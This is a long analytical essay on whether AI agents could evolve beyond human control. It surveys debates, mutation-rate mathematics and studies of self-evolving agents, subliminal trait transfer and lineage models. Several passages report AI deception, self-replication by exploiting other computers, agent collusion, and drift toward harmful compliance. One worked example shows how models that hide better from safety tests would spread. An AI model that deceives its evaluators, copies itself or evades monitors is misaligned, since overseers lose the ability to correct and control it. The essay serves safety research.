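Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that even deliberate breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, because they cannot predict what a system will do from its internal workings. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. A more useful system may also be harder to control.

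In a further essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that until recently every breeder selected by behaviour alone. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes, so this kind of selection can succeed.

Breeders could also recover from their mistakes, so dog breeding offers no reassurance about rare but catastrophic failures in AI systems. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A poisonous potato harms the people who eat it, but growers can then discard the variety. An AI system may have millions of users by the time a fault appears. If it fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, 10,000 independent tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but a billion tasks would produce about 1,000 failures.

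Deception would make testing even less reliable. Müller and colleagues wrote in April that AI systems already showed some skill at deception, and that safety measures had failed to remove hidden triggers, which are inputs that set off behaviour a system does not otherwise show. Boudry considers it premature to call this deception, because language models learn from human writing and produce deceitful text when it fits a story, just as they declare undying love in a romance. Natural selection would be responsible only if deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones over many generations, but in practice companies retrain models that behave badly.

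Müller and colleagues replied that the deception could give a system leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. The system might use that leverage to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation, which would make uncontrolled evolution possible.

Boudry answers that deception in the biological sense requires something with a stake in the result. A moth does not know that its wing markings mislead predators, but the genes for those markings become more common when predators are fooled. A language model in use has no such stake, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

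That may be true of a single conversation, but it is less convincing about the decision to release a model. If developers withhold models that look dangerous in tests, the test results affect how many copies are made. In the earlier example, a selfish trait that developers detect 20 per cent of the time has an effective fitness of 0.88 and dies out. A version that hides better, and is detected only 5 per cent of the time, has a fitness of 1.045 and spreads. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, it would take about 104 rounds to reach half. If each round were a new commercial model, developers would have years to notice, as Boudry and Friederich argue. They would have much less time if an automated process tested and copied hundreds of versions.

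#### How near is uncontrolled evolution?

The April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled the reproduction of AI systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues describe as a step towards an ecosystem, still selects its agents largely on coding tests that people chose.

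Müller and colleagues said Boudry had misread their comparison, which meant that people knew the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic and could have restricted them. They also cited experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that the copying was not yet a result of evolution, but said it made a transition to ecosystem conditions possible.

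But copying alone does not produce selection, and complex adaptations need many rounds of it. Boudry gives two estimates of how many rounds of selection a drive for dominance would need: "thousands of generations" in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and "millions of rounds" in *What Does AI Want?*. If agents copied themselves once an hour, 5,000 generations would take about seven months, and 3 million would take more than 300 years. The long history of coronaviruses is a poor guide to the time available, because software generations can be much shorter and an agent could pass on what it had learned.

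Feral AI systems would also start with traits they acquired under human control. A reader of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* observed that feral dogs, unlike wolves, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. Escaped AI systems might likewise stay docile for a while, and they would keep every skill their developers had given them.

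The two sides also disagree about what would happen next. Müller and colleagues list the collapse of human society as one possible outcome. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt the feral ones. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. Boudry notes one exception, the large animals that early humans drove to extinction, but thinks feral AI would face opponents more capable than those animals were. His argument assumes that the obedient systems will be at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

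Neither side can reliably quantify the danger, so they also disagree about how to act without an estimate. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and say the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of going without a technology, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. But Boudry allows that a stricter rule might be justified for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

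#### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that natural selection can act on software, that breeding differs fundamentally from uncontrolled evolution, and that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. Boudry also endorses Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. But they disagree about whether scattered users count as breeders, whether greater intelligence will weaken control, and how close AI is to escaping it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want reproduction to remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Boudry thinks the present, looser arrangement is working.

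A letter to the same journal points out that nobody has defined where breeding ends and an ecosystem begins. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess five properties of an AI system:

1. whether it can start new copies of itself;
2. whether its memories, tools, code or instructions persist in later versions;
3. whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting itself or merging with other models;
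4. what selection pressures act on it, including benchmarks, market success and the ability to avoid removal;
5. what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

They would also require developers of powerful agents to record each system's ancestry, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. The fourth property covers both performance on a breeder's benchmark and survival in the wild, so it would not by itself distinguish the two conditions. An archive of coding agents in a sealed laboratory could have persistent code, plenty of variation and strong selection. The first and fifth properties, whether agents can start their own copies and where they can put them, would show whether people could still decide which ones multiplied.

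## Can heritable variation be kept low enough?

A designer could try to prevent selection by copying agents accurately, but the accuracy needed depends heavily on population size.

### How long a better variant takes

Suppose every new copy has a small probability *u* of being a heritable variant that reproduces 1 per cent faster than the others. In each generation, *N* new copies replace the *N* existing agents, so about *Nu* of these variants appear. By Haldane's rule, only a fraction 2*s* of them take hold, where *s* is the advantage of 0.01, so the average wait for one that does is

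$$\frac{1}{2sNu}\ \text{generations}.$$

With a million agents and *u* at one in a billion, a variant appears about once every 1,000 generations. One in 50 takes hold, so the wait for a successful variant is about 50,000 generations. It then takes another 1,000 or so to reach half the population. If designers make *u* a thousand times smaller, the wait grows to about 50 million generations.

A trillion agents with the original *u* produce about 1,000 of these variants in every generation, and about 20 of them take hold. The population no longer has to wait for a variant, only for the variants to multiply. Let *y* be the number of variants for each ordinary agent. Every generation multiplies *y* by 1 + *s*, and copying errors add about *u* to it, so after *t* generations

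$$y \approx \frac{u}{s}(1+s)^t.$$

The variants make up half the population when *y* reaches 1, which happens after roughly

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(s/u)}{s}$$

generations. Here *s*/*u* is ten million, so *t* is about 1,600. Making *u* a thousand times smaller affects only the logarithm and adds about 700 generations.

| Agents | *u* | New variants per generation | Generations until one takes hold | Generations until variants reach half |
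|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million | One in a billion | 0.001 | 50,000 | About 51,000 |
| A million | One in a trillion | 0.000001 | 50 million | About 50 million |
| A trillion | One in a billion | 1,000 | Less than 1 | About 1,600 |
| A trillion | One in a trillion | 1 | 50 | About 2,300 |

The pattern changes when the population produces about one useful variant per generation. Below that rate, improving copying accuracy lengthens the delay proportionally, but above it, the same improvement adds little delay unless it brings the population back below that rate.

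The calculation assumes that agents keep replacing each other, that the advantage stays at 1 per cent, and that a single change is enough to produce it. It also counts only useful variants. If one copying error in a million were useful, a *u* of one in a billion would mean one copy in 1,000 contained an error of some kind. A design would be much safer if no single error helped. If an improvement needed two particular errors in the same copy, each with a probability of one in a billion, a trillion agents would produce it about once in a million generations. They would produce it sooner if agents with only one of the errors could survive and multiply.

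A thousandfold reduction in errors is modest for computers. A 64-bit checksum misses a random change about once in 18 billion billion cases. If the trillion agents used one, and no error could disable the check itself, a variant that takes hold would take about a billion billion generations to appear. At one generation a second, that is roughly 30 billion years. Even an enormous population could therefore keep random copying errors from giving selection any variants to act on.

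But a checksum does not catch changes that an agent makes to itself before copying, such as saving a new memory. The relevant *u* includes every heritable change that increases copying, whatever its source, so it can be far higher than the copying machinery's error rate.

### Computer viruses

Computer viruses have copied themselves in huge numbers for decades, almost without error. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, call exact copying "self-replication" and reserve "self-reproduction" for copying that allows heritable changes. The mathematician John von Neumann, who designed the first theoretical self-reproducing machine in the 1940s, required such a machine to be able to pass on mutations. His design could, but nothing in its surroundings caused mutations, so it would not have evolved.

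Most computer viruses are in a similar position. A random change to a compiled program usually breaks it, and people write nearly all new versions. Macro viruses, small programs stored inside documents, were an exception. They spread widely in the 1990s through Microsoft Word. Antivirus researchers such as Vesselin Bontchev found that Word sometimes damaged a macro while copying it, and that the damaged virus could still spread. Word interpreted macros line by line, so a fault in a line that rarely ran might do no harm. Viruses made of several macros could also lose one or pick up an unrelated one from an infected document, and later copies inherited the change.

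These accidents produced viable variants, which anti-virus programs had to recognise, but they did not build up into new abilities. Macros tolerated errors that would have crashed an ordinary program, so a higher share of errors produced variants that worked. Many AI agents have instructions in plain English, which tolerates errors even better. A language model can usually follow a note with a missing word or two sentences swapped.

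Variation can also arise when the copying rules never fail. Sayama and Nehaniv review evoloops, self-copying grid patterns that Hiroki Sayama introduced in 1999. The rules are deterministic, but when neighbouring loops collide, the collision can alter the instructions inside a loop, which then passes the change on. The loops evolved by natural selection although the computer made no random errors. Programs that share memory or exchange data could change each other in the same way, and a checksum would catch this only if something compared each program with a protected original.

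### Networks that learn to copy themselves

In most computer models of evolution, the programmer sets the mutation rate. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, let it arise from the replicators' own copying mistakes. Each neural network had a genotype of 100 bits, which a separate program translated into the code for building the network. The network then trained on two tasks at once, recognising handwritten digits and copying strings of bits. Its accuracy on the digits determined its expected number of offspring. To reproduce, it had to copy its own genotype, and any bit it got wrong was a mutation. If a mutation made the code invalid, the offspring died.

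Shvartzman and Ram started with 1,000 identical networks and ran them for 6,000 generations. Imperfect copying alone supplied enough variation for 24 mutations to spread through the population, and average fitness rose. The translating program helped because the researchers had trained it to tolerate small errors, so most mutations changed the network slightly or not at all.

The mutation rate evolved too. At the start, networks made an average of two to seven errors per copy. By the last 500 generations, they averaged 0.04. An inherited setting determined how each network's training was split between copying and digits, and mutations that shifted the balance towards copying tended to spread. In two cases, such shifts reduced copying errors by 1.8 to 13 per cent, while accuracy on the digits fell by less than 0.1 per cent.

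Selection often lowers mutation rates because harmful mutations are much more common than helpful ones. If 4 per cent of one lineage's offspring have a harmful mutation and only 2 per cent of another's do, the second lineage leaves about 2 per cent more healthy offspring. The benefit shrinks as copying improves. Going from 0.04 per cent to 0.02 per cent adds only one healthy offspring in 5,000, and in a population of 1,000, chance would outweigh such a small advantage. Greater accuracy may also have drawbacks, as it did for these networks. Selection therefore tends to leave some errors in place, and a designer who wants fewer has to deliberately put resources into preventing them.

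Strains with high mutation rates sometimes outcompete others. If a bacterial strain makes up 1 per cent of a population and mutates 100 times as often as the rest, it produces about half of the useful new mutations. If one of the strain's useful mutations spreads through the population, the high mutation rate spreads with it, because bacteria mostly inherit their genes as a block. This is most likely when the environment has just changed and many improvements are available. Later, harmful mutations become the greater problem and the rate may fall again. Shvartzman and Ram cite a long-running experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in which a mutation raised the error rate, and two later mutations reduced it by about 56 and 36 per cent.

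A mutation that increases copying errors can also be useful. In the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, some of these mutations provide resistance to hydrogen peroxide. Among the neural networks, a mutation in generation 805 moved one layer from copying to digit recognition. Recognition accuracy rose from 93 to 96 per cent, but copying errors rose from under 0.02 to 5.5 per copy, and only 6 per cent of the offspring were viable. One surviving offspring had six new mutations, which together restored accurate copying. Three of them reversed earlier changes. The other three later spread through the whole population, so a single generation of very inaccurate copying had a lasting effect.

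The networks made 2.3 times as many copying errors when Shvartzman and Ram replaced the handwritten digits with random images. A test of copying accuracy under normal conditions could therefore underestimate the error rate under unfamiliar ones. That is a reason to keep copying separate from an agent's other work, as ordinary file copying does.

### Engineered bacteria

Biologists who engineer bacteria have already tried to prevent selection from undoing their designs. They usually add a *genetic circuit*, a set of genes that makes the cell do something useful to people, such as produce a drug. The circuit uses energy and materials that the cell would otherwise use to grow. *Genetic controllers for enhancing the evolutionary longevity of synthetic gene circuits* explains that cells with the circuit therefore divide more slowly, which gives an advantage to any mutant whose circuit is broken.

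Engineered cells can lose their designed function quickly. Sleight, Bartley and colleagues (2010), in *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits*, grew *E. coli* with a circuit that stopped working in fewer than 20 generations. *Probing the orthogonality and robustness of the mammalian RNA-binding protein Musashi-1* reports on ten populations making a fluorescent protein. Most lost parts of its gene, and the glow faded within about three days, or 20 generations. *Measuring the burden of hundreds of BioBricks defines an evolutionary limit* describes extreme cases in which biologists cannot maintain a design because mutants dominate before a single engineered cell has grown into a small laboratory culture.

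Mutations are accidental, but the circuit that Sleight and colleagues studied failed predictably, because the same deletion kept recurring. The circuit contained two nearly identical stretches of DNA, and cells tended to lose everything between them. When the researchers redesigned the two stretches to have nothing in common, the circuit took more than twice as long to lose half its function.

That redesign made the damaging mutation rarer. Calculation suggests that in a large population, reducing the mutants' advantage would often help more. Suppose one cell division in a million breaks a circuit, and the mutants leave 10 per cent more descendants per generation. They make up half the population after about 120 generations. Making the mutation ten times rarer delays this until about generation 145, while halving the advantage delays it until about generation 220.

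Several designs reduce or remove the advantage. *Applications of synthetic biology in biomedicine*, a review, reports that Byrom and Darlington developed a genetic controller that uses negative feedback to make circuits last almost three times as long. Another method, STABLES, joins the useful gene to one the cell needs to live, so a mutation that destroys both kills the cell. Similarly, if a nanodevice used the same part for copying and for braking, a mutation that destroyed that part would make the device fail.

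Williams and Murray (2022), in *Integrase-mediated differentiation circuits improve evolutionary stability of burdensome and toxic functions*, divided the work among bacteria instead. Some cells reproduce without performing the costly function. Others switch permanently to performing it, which limits their ability to multiply. A cell that loses the function after switching gains less from the loss, because it has few divisions left. Animals divide work similarly between body cells and egg and sperm cells.

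These designs slow the loss without requiring perfect copying. The equivalent for AI agents would be to make safe behaviour take little extra time or compute. If a safety check slows an agent down, versions without it have the same kind of advantage as bacteria that have lost their circuit, and fewer copying errors would only delay their spread.

### Agents that learn from experience

A checksum can't keep a learning agent constant, because the agent's designers want it to change. Researchers have recently begun to measure whether such agents still behave as they did originally. They often use "drift" to mean steady change in one direction, whereas biologists use it to mean change by chance. Random changes make agents differ from one another, which gives selection variation to act on. A steady change that affects every agent equally belongs to the Price equation's transmission term and leaves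 the agents as alike as before. It produces variation only if some agents change more than others, for example because they have had different experiences.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested agents that could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool or by reasoning alone. The tool cost more, but the agents needed it for many hard problems. The researchers had trained one version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool. They then gave it easy problems that it could solve more cheaply without the tool, and added its choices and rewards to its next input. After five rounds, its tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57.3 to 17.2 per cent, and its accuracy from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent. The version without this training also used the tool less, but its accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

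The change was systematic, since all four models tested used the tool less at the end than at the beginning. This happened because the reward favoured methods that used fewer resources on easy problems, and the agents extended those methods to hard ones. The model's weights did not change, so clearing the history would presumably restore the agent's original behaviour, but a copy that received the history would inherit the new habit.

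In a second experiment, Han and colleagues used eight agents they had trained not to collude. Each agent chose whether to collude, then saw what the others had chosen and earned. If enough agents colluded, the colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent; if too few did, it shrank by 20 per cent. When success required only two or four colluders, collusion rose over three rounds, in one run from five agents to seven and then to all eight. When success required six or eight, early failures often drove collusion almost to zero. The agents shifted together toward whichever choice their experience had rewarded, so learning could strengthen their trained behaviour as well as weaken it.

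Other studies have found that safety can decline even when misbehaviour isn't rewarded. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on software repairs for three rounds and write down strategies for later use. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this work, but only 54.4 per cent when it could see its notes, though its weights had not changed. They also followed models that trained themselves on coding problems they had invented. Safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, and because this training changed the weights, deleting notes would not reverse the decline.

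Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, provide the clearest evidence that such changes are systematic. They let agents based on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests in three sets of tests. All seven agents carried out more of the harmful requests in all three sets, whereas random errors would have made some agents safer. With GPT-4o, for example, the rate on one set of web tasks rose from 37 to 50 per cent.

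The content of the stored experience, rather than its length, made the agents carry out more harmful requests. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with an equal amount of extra description, GPT-4o carried out 38 per cent of the harmful requests, close to the original figure. The experience came from successful tasks, which taught the agents how to get things done but included no examples of when to refuse. The agents did not recover, even in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding examples of refusals reduced the problem, but also led the agents to refuse some harmless requests.

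Both random and systematic effects appear in *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), which compared assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with identical assistants that could not. One self-modifying assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. In the final tests, the self-modifying assistants failed 316 times out of 720 and the fixed ones never did. Those numbers exaggerate the difference, because the researchers had searched for tasks that only the fixed assistants would complete safely.

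The results for every task the search tried are more informative. The self-modifying assistants failed on 1,105 of 3,435 tasks and the fixed ones on 833. On 514 tasks only the self-modifying assistant failed, and on 242 only the fixed one did. If self-modification made no difference, the last two numbers should be about equal. The 242 cases suggest how much behaviour varies for other reasons, including chance, and the 272 additional cases in which only the self-modifying assistant failed are a systematic effect. The search still favoured tasks on which self-modification did harm, so the experiment does not measure how often it does harm in ordinary use.

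Judging whether a change is acceptable is much harder than detecting that a file has changed. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read one model's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. If a check on heritable changes worked equally well, it would make *u* about 3.4 times smaller. In the example with a trillion agents, that would delay the variants by only about 120 generations. The monitor was worst at catching faults inside tools, where the agent's reasoning could look harmless.

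*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that experiments in which someone attacks an agent cannot show how often agents get worse on their own. A proper test needs harmless material to learn from, the same safety questions throughout, and a record of which changes the agent accepted or rejected. Zhao and colleagues meet the first two requirements. Their results show that harmless experience can make agents less safe, but not how common this is among agents in everyday use.

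*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) goes further and argues mathematically that a society of agents that keeps evolving in complete isolation must become less safe. It gives examples of conversations that went wrong on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but doesn't measure how often this happened. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* treats the argument as a design constraint because the argument depends on formal assumptions. The conclusion doesn't apply if the agents aren't completely isolated, for instance if people keep correcting them from outside.

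### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text that another wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits that the text never mentions, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often began to name owls as its favourite animal, although it had never seen the instruction.

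The effect is strongest when teacher and student start as the same model. One explanation, called token entanglement, is that a model's preferences are connected to details of its output that look meaningless to people. Making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, and training a model with the same connections on those numbers makes "owl" more likely.

Researchers disagreed about how robust this is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of training that needs less computation because it adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. In one test, a student model named wolves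 about half the time when its opening instructions matched those used in training and 13 per cent of the time without them, compared with about 9 per cent before training.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced part of this result to the training settings. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the smallest additions passed on the trait most strongly. A student trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats named cats 87 per cent of the time with the smallest addition, and 3 per cent of the time when the researchers trained the whole model. Other ways of limiting how much a model can change during training also strengthened the effect, so LoRA is not the only cause. Using more lists strengthened it too, and with far more data, students could acquire the preference even when the whole model was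 trained. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar increase with more data in models that handle images.

Harmful habits of action can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a love of cats. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts whenever it could. They had it write plans for safe tasks, such as listing the contents of a folder, and removed every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. When given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, student models trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model.

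Part of that increase did not come from the teacher's habit. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4 per cent, apparently because the short plans taught them to act at once. Dang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. The deletion teacher's students destroyed something in 33.9 per cent of trials, compared with 11.2 per cent for students of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions and 6.4 per cent for the original model. A second AI model checked the 1,200 training plans for signs of deletion and found only one more to remove, and removing it did not reduce the effect.

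On average the students moved towards their teacher's habit, but with a lot of random variation. Three repetitions of the main experiment produced rates of 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent, and removing the single plan that the second model found raised the lowest of these to 27.8 per cent. A trait can therefore be heritable without appearing in anything an inspector would read, and successors of the same teacher can inherit it to very different degrees.

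Training successors on a different model's output would reduce this transmission of hidden traits but might not stop it. When Dang and colleagues used a student from a different model family, its rate rose 9 percentage points above its starting level, compared with 34 points when student and teacher began as the same model. An agent that trains its successor from a copy of itself would use the pairing that passes on hidden traits most easily.

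## Does deliberate redesign remove variation or supply it?

An agent that designs its own successor passes on deliberate changes as well as accidental ones. Each round of redesign adds variation for selection to act on if agents arrive at different improvements, but if they all arrive at the same one, they become more alike until there are no differences left to select between.

### Two lineages that both improve

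In the Price equation, an edit first appears in the transmission term, because it makes a successor differ from its parent. It affects the selection term in the next round if agents with different edits leave different numbers of copies.

Suppose two lineages start with identical agents, and each has half of a large population. Every agent leaves one copy in the first round. In each round, agents in one lineage redesign their successors to copy themselves 2 per cent faster, while agents in the other manage only 1 per cent. A random cull keeps the population at a constant size. If the trait *z* is the copying rate itself, the two terms develop like this:

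| Round | Faster improvers' share at the start | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | +0.0150 |
| 11 | 61% | +0.0027 | +0.0195 |
| 21 | 87% | +0.0056 | +0.0278 |
| 31 | 99% | +0.0016 | +0.0360 |

Selection has no effect in the first round because the agents are still identical. Their edits then create a difference in copying rate, and selection favours the faster improvers. The slower improvers keep improving, and after 30 rounds they copy themselves 35 per cent faster than they did at the start, but their share of the population has fallen from half to little more than 1 per cent.

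Selection accounts for at most a fifth of the rise in the average copying rate in any round, and design accounts for the rest. But if we used *z* to record each agent's lineage instead, the transmission term would be zero and selection would account for the entire change. How much of the change comes from design therefore depends on which trait we measure.

The selection term stays at zero if both lineages make the same changes, or if their changes differ but don't affect copying. For example, one lineage might get better at chess and the other at translation, while their owners copy both equally often.

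Agents with the same intentions may end up with different designs. Suppose 1,000 identical agents each attempt one edit a round, and each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success. After ten rounds, about one agent will have succeeded every time and about one will have failed every time. If each success speeds up copying by 2 per cent, the luckiest agent now copies itself 22 per cent faster than the unluckiest. The agents could prevent this by sharing every successful edit, but only if they have a reliable way to share and all of them use it.

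Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built mathematical models of cultural evolution in the 1980s, similarly distinguished *guided variation* from selection. In guided variation, people learn a practice, improve it by their own efforts and teach the improved version. Selection occurs when people who follow one version have more pupils or more children than people who follow another. If every potter in a village discovers the same improvement to a glaze, guided variation produces transformational change in Levins and Lewontin's sense, and there are no differences for selection to act on.

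### Programs on a branching tree

Harris models a population of AI programs in which redesign and selection both operate. Each program *m* designs a successor *n* with probability $Q_{nm}$. People decide how much computing to give to the program's descendants, and this amount, $f_m$, is its fitness. If $y_m$ is the amount of program *m* in one generation, the amount of program *n* in the next is

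$$y_n' = \sum_m Q_{nm} f_m y_m.$$

People control the programs' fitnesses, because they can refuse to run a program, but they don't control the design probabilities, which depend on how the programs work.

In most biological models, mutations can reverse, so a population can return to an earlier type, but Harris's programs form a tree whose branches never rejoin. The number of different programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage that keeps designing more complex successors is very unlikely to arrive at the same program twice.

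Fitness does not have to rise on such a tree. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, so the tree is a single line. The fitnesses along it can take any values, including 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on towards zero. People cannot move resources to a better program because each generation contains only one. In the Price equation, the selection term is always zero, and the transmission term is negative when fitness falls. Harris admits that it seems odd for an intelligent system to keep designing worse successors, but adds that a temporary decline might be necessary for long-term success.

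A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to its descendants. Harris uses a quantity called the *lineage exponent*, which is the factor by which a lineage grows per generation in the long run. If one unit of program *n* has $Z_n(s)$ units of descendants after *s* generations, its lineage exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

Suppose people give program A twice as much computing as program B, but all of A's later descendants have a fitness of 1 and all of B's have a fitness of 1.1. After one generation, A's lineage is twice the size of B's. B's lineage overtakes it in the ninth generation, and A's share then shrinks towards zero. Harris proves that a lineage with a higher long-run growth rate always takes over from one with a lower rate. Some lineages alternate between ever longer good and bad periods, so they have no settled rate, and two such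 lineages may keep overtaking each other.

A branch cannot grow faster in the long run than the lineage that contains it, so the lineage exponent can only stay the same or fall from parent to descendant. If every lineage has a settled growth rate, selection gradually removes the branches whose exponent has fallen below the founder's.

Engineers have tried to apply the same idea in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* calls the machine's measure clade-level metaproductivity, where a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure can only use descendants that already exist, while Harris's exponent depends on the whole future of the lineage.

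#### When fitness must rise

Harris looked for conditions that would rule out the decline. One is that every program has at least some fixed probability of designing a successor as fit as itself. This sets a lower bound on the population's long-run growth, but average fitness can still go up and down forever.

A stronger condition does guarantee progress. Suppose every program's successor has at least a fixed positive probability, $\eta$, of being a *locked* copy, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. If the fitness of reachable programs also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest value the tree allows. The proof requires one minimum that holds for all programs, so it is not enough for each program to have some chance of making a locked copy.

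The proof compares two groups. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and $\eta$ is 10 per cent.

1. Put every locked program with a fitness above 1.9 in the first group, and all other programs in the second.
2. Programs in the first group multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation, and all their descendants stay in that group.
3. In the second group, programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9.
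4. The second group can also contain unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.9. At least 10 per cent of their successors are locked copies, which belong to the first group. What remains in the second group multiplies by at most 2 × 0.9, or 1.8.
5. The first group therefore grows faster and eventually makes up almost the whole population.

The same argument works with any number below 2 in place of 1.9, so average fitness gets as close to 2 as we like.

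Locked copies never improve, but they can strengthen selection in a population that is also redesigning itself, because they keep improvements that redesign would otherwise lose. Suppose one program in a million has a fitness of 2 and all the others have a fitness of 1. If its successors are no better than anyone else's, its lineage doubles its share once and then stops gaining. If instead a tenth of its successors are locked copies, those copies double in number every generation and make up half of the population within 24 generations. Goal preservation can likewise strengthen selection between lineages with different goals.

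The guarantee disappears if fitness has no upper limit. A new program might then be so successful that its descendants far outnumber all earlier locked copies, even though most of its successors are useless. If this happened repeatedly, a large part of the population could have near-zero fitness at any time while average fitness rose without limit.

#### What people reward

Convergence to maximum fitness is desirable only if fitness reflects what people want. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two independently evolving parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. Under the locking condition, both parts rise to their highest reachable values, because the sum cannot reach its maximum while either falls short. This result depends on programs being able to become more deceptive without becoming less capable. If deception took effort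 away from a program's work, the fittest combination might include less deception.

Harris suggests basing fitness on automatic tests instead of human judgement. Programs could still cheat on the tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people. If a single bad program could do unlimited harm, even a well-chosen measure would not rule out disaster, because a population with excellent average fitness could still produce such a program.

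In Harris's model, programs cannot communicate, merge their code or change their design strategy in response to rivals. They also depend on people for computing, but the mathematics doesn't depend on where fitness comes from. If agents paid for their own servers, *f* would measure how much computing they could buy.

### When every lineage aims at the same target

Harris's programs diverge because nothing draws them towards a common design. Lo and Zhao study the opposite case, in which one behaviour is best and each lineage can move towards it.

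In their model, individuals choose between two actions. In each generation, one action succeeds for everyone who chose it and the other leaves no offspring. If the first action succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 60 per cent of members choose it. A lineage that always chose the first action would die out the first time it failed. If a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses an action that succeeds with probability *p*, the growth it loses by not matching *p* is

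$$R_p(f) = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

Lo and Zhao suppose that the environment changes and *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the behaviour that is best for the new value, and the rest still behave as if *p* were 0.4. The formula gives a loss of 0.081, so the adapted lineage gains on the others by about 8 per cent per generation in the long run.

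Darwinian populations adapt by selection alone, Lamarckian ones also learn, and agent-directed ones also search among variants of themselves. Learning closes 10 per cent of a lineage's remaining gap in each generation. Before the learning, each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best. Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories and measured how long the population took to eliminate 99 per cent of its initial loss:

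| Type of evolution | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 2 variants | 4.9 |
| Agent-directed, 5 variants | 4.1 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 3.9 |

When the adapted lineage is very rare, making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations to the time the Darwinian population takes to adapt. If that lineage is absent, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation.

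This ranking holds only if learning is fast enough. With the numbers above, Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run if learning closes more than about 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. When learning closes only 1 per cent, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, more than the Darwinian population needs with no learning. Slow learning helps at first, but it also makes the two lineages more alike, so the adapted lineage loses its advantage before it can take over. Here deliberate improvement slows adaptation by removing variation.

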